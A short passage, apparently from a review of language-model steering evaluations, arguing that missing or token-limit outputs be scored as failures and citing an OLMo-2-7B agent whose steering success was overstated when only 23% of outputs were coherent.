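- **Failures as failures.** Vitenko counts an answer as wrong if it is missing or reaches the token limit. Pinto's OLMo-2-7B agent, which looked almost perfectly steered when only 23% of its outputs were coherent, shows what happens otherwise. If the rest had counted as failures, its success rate could have been no higher than 23%.
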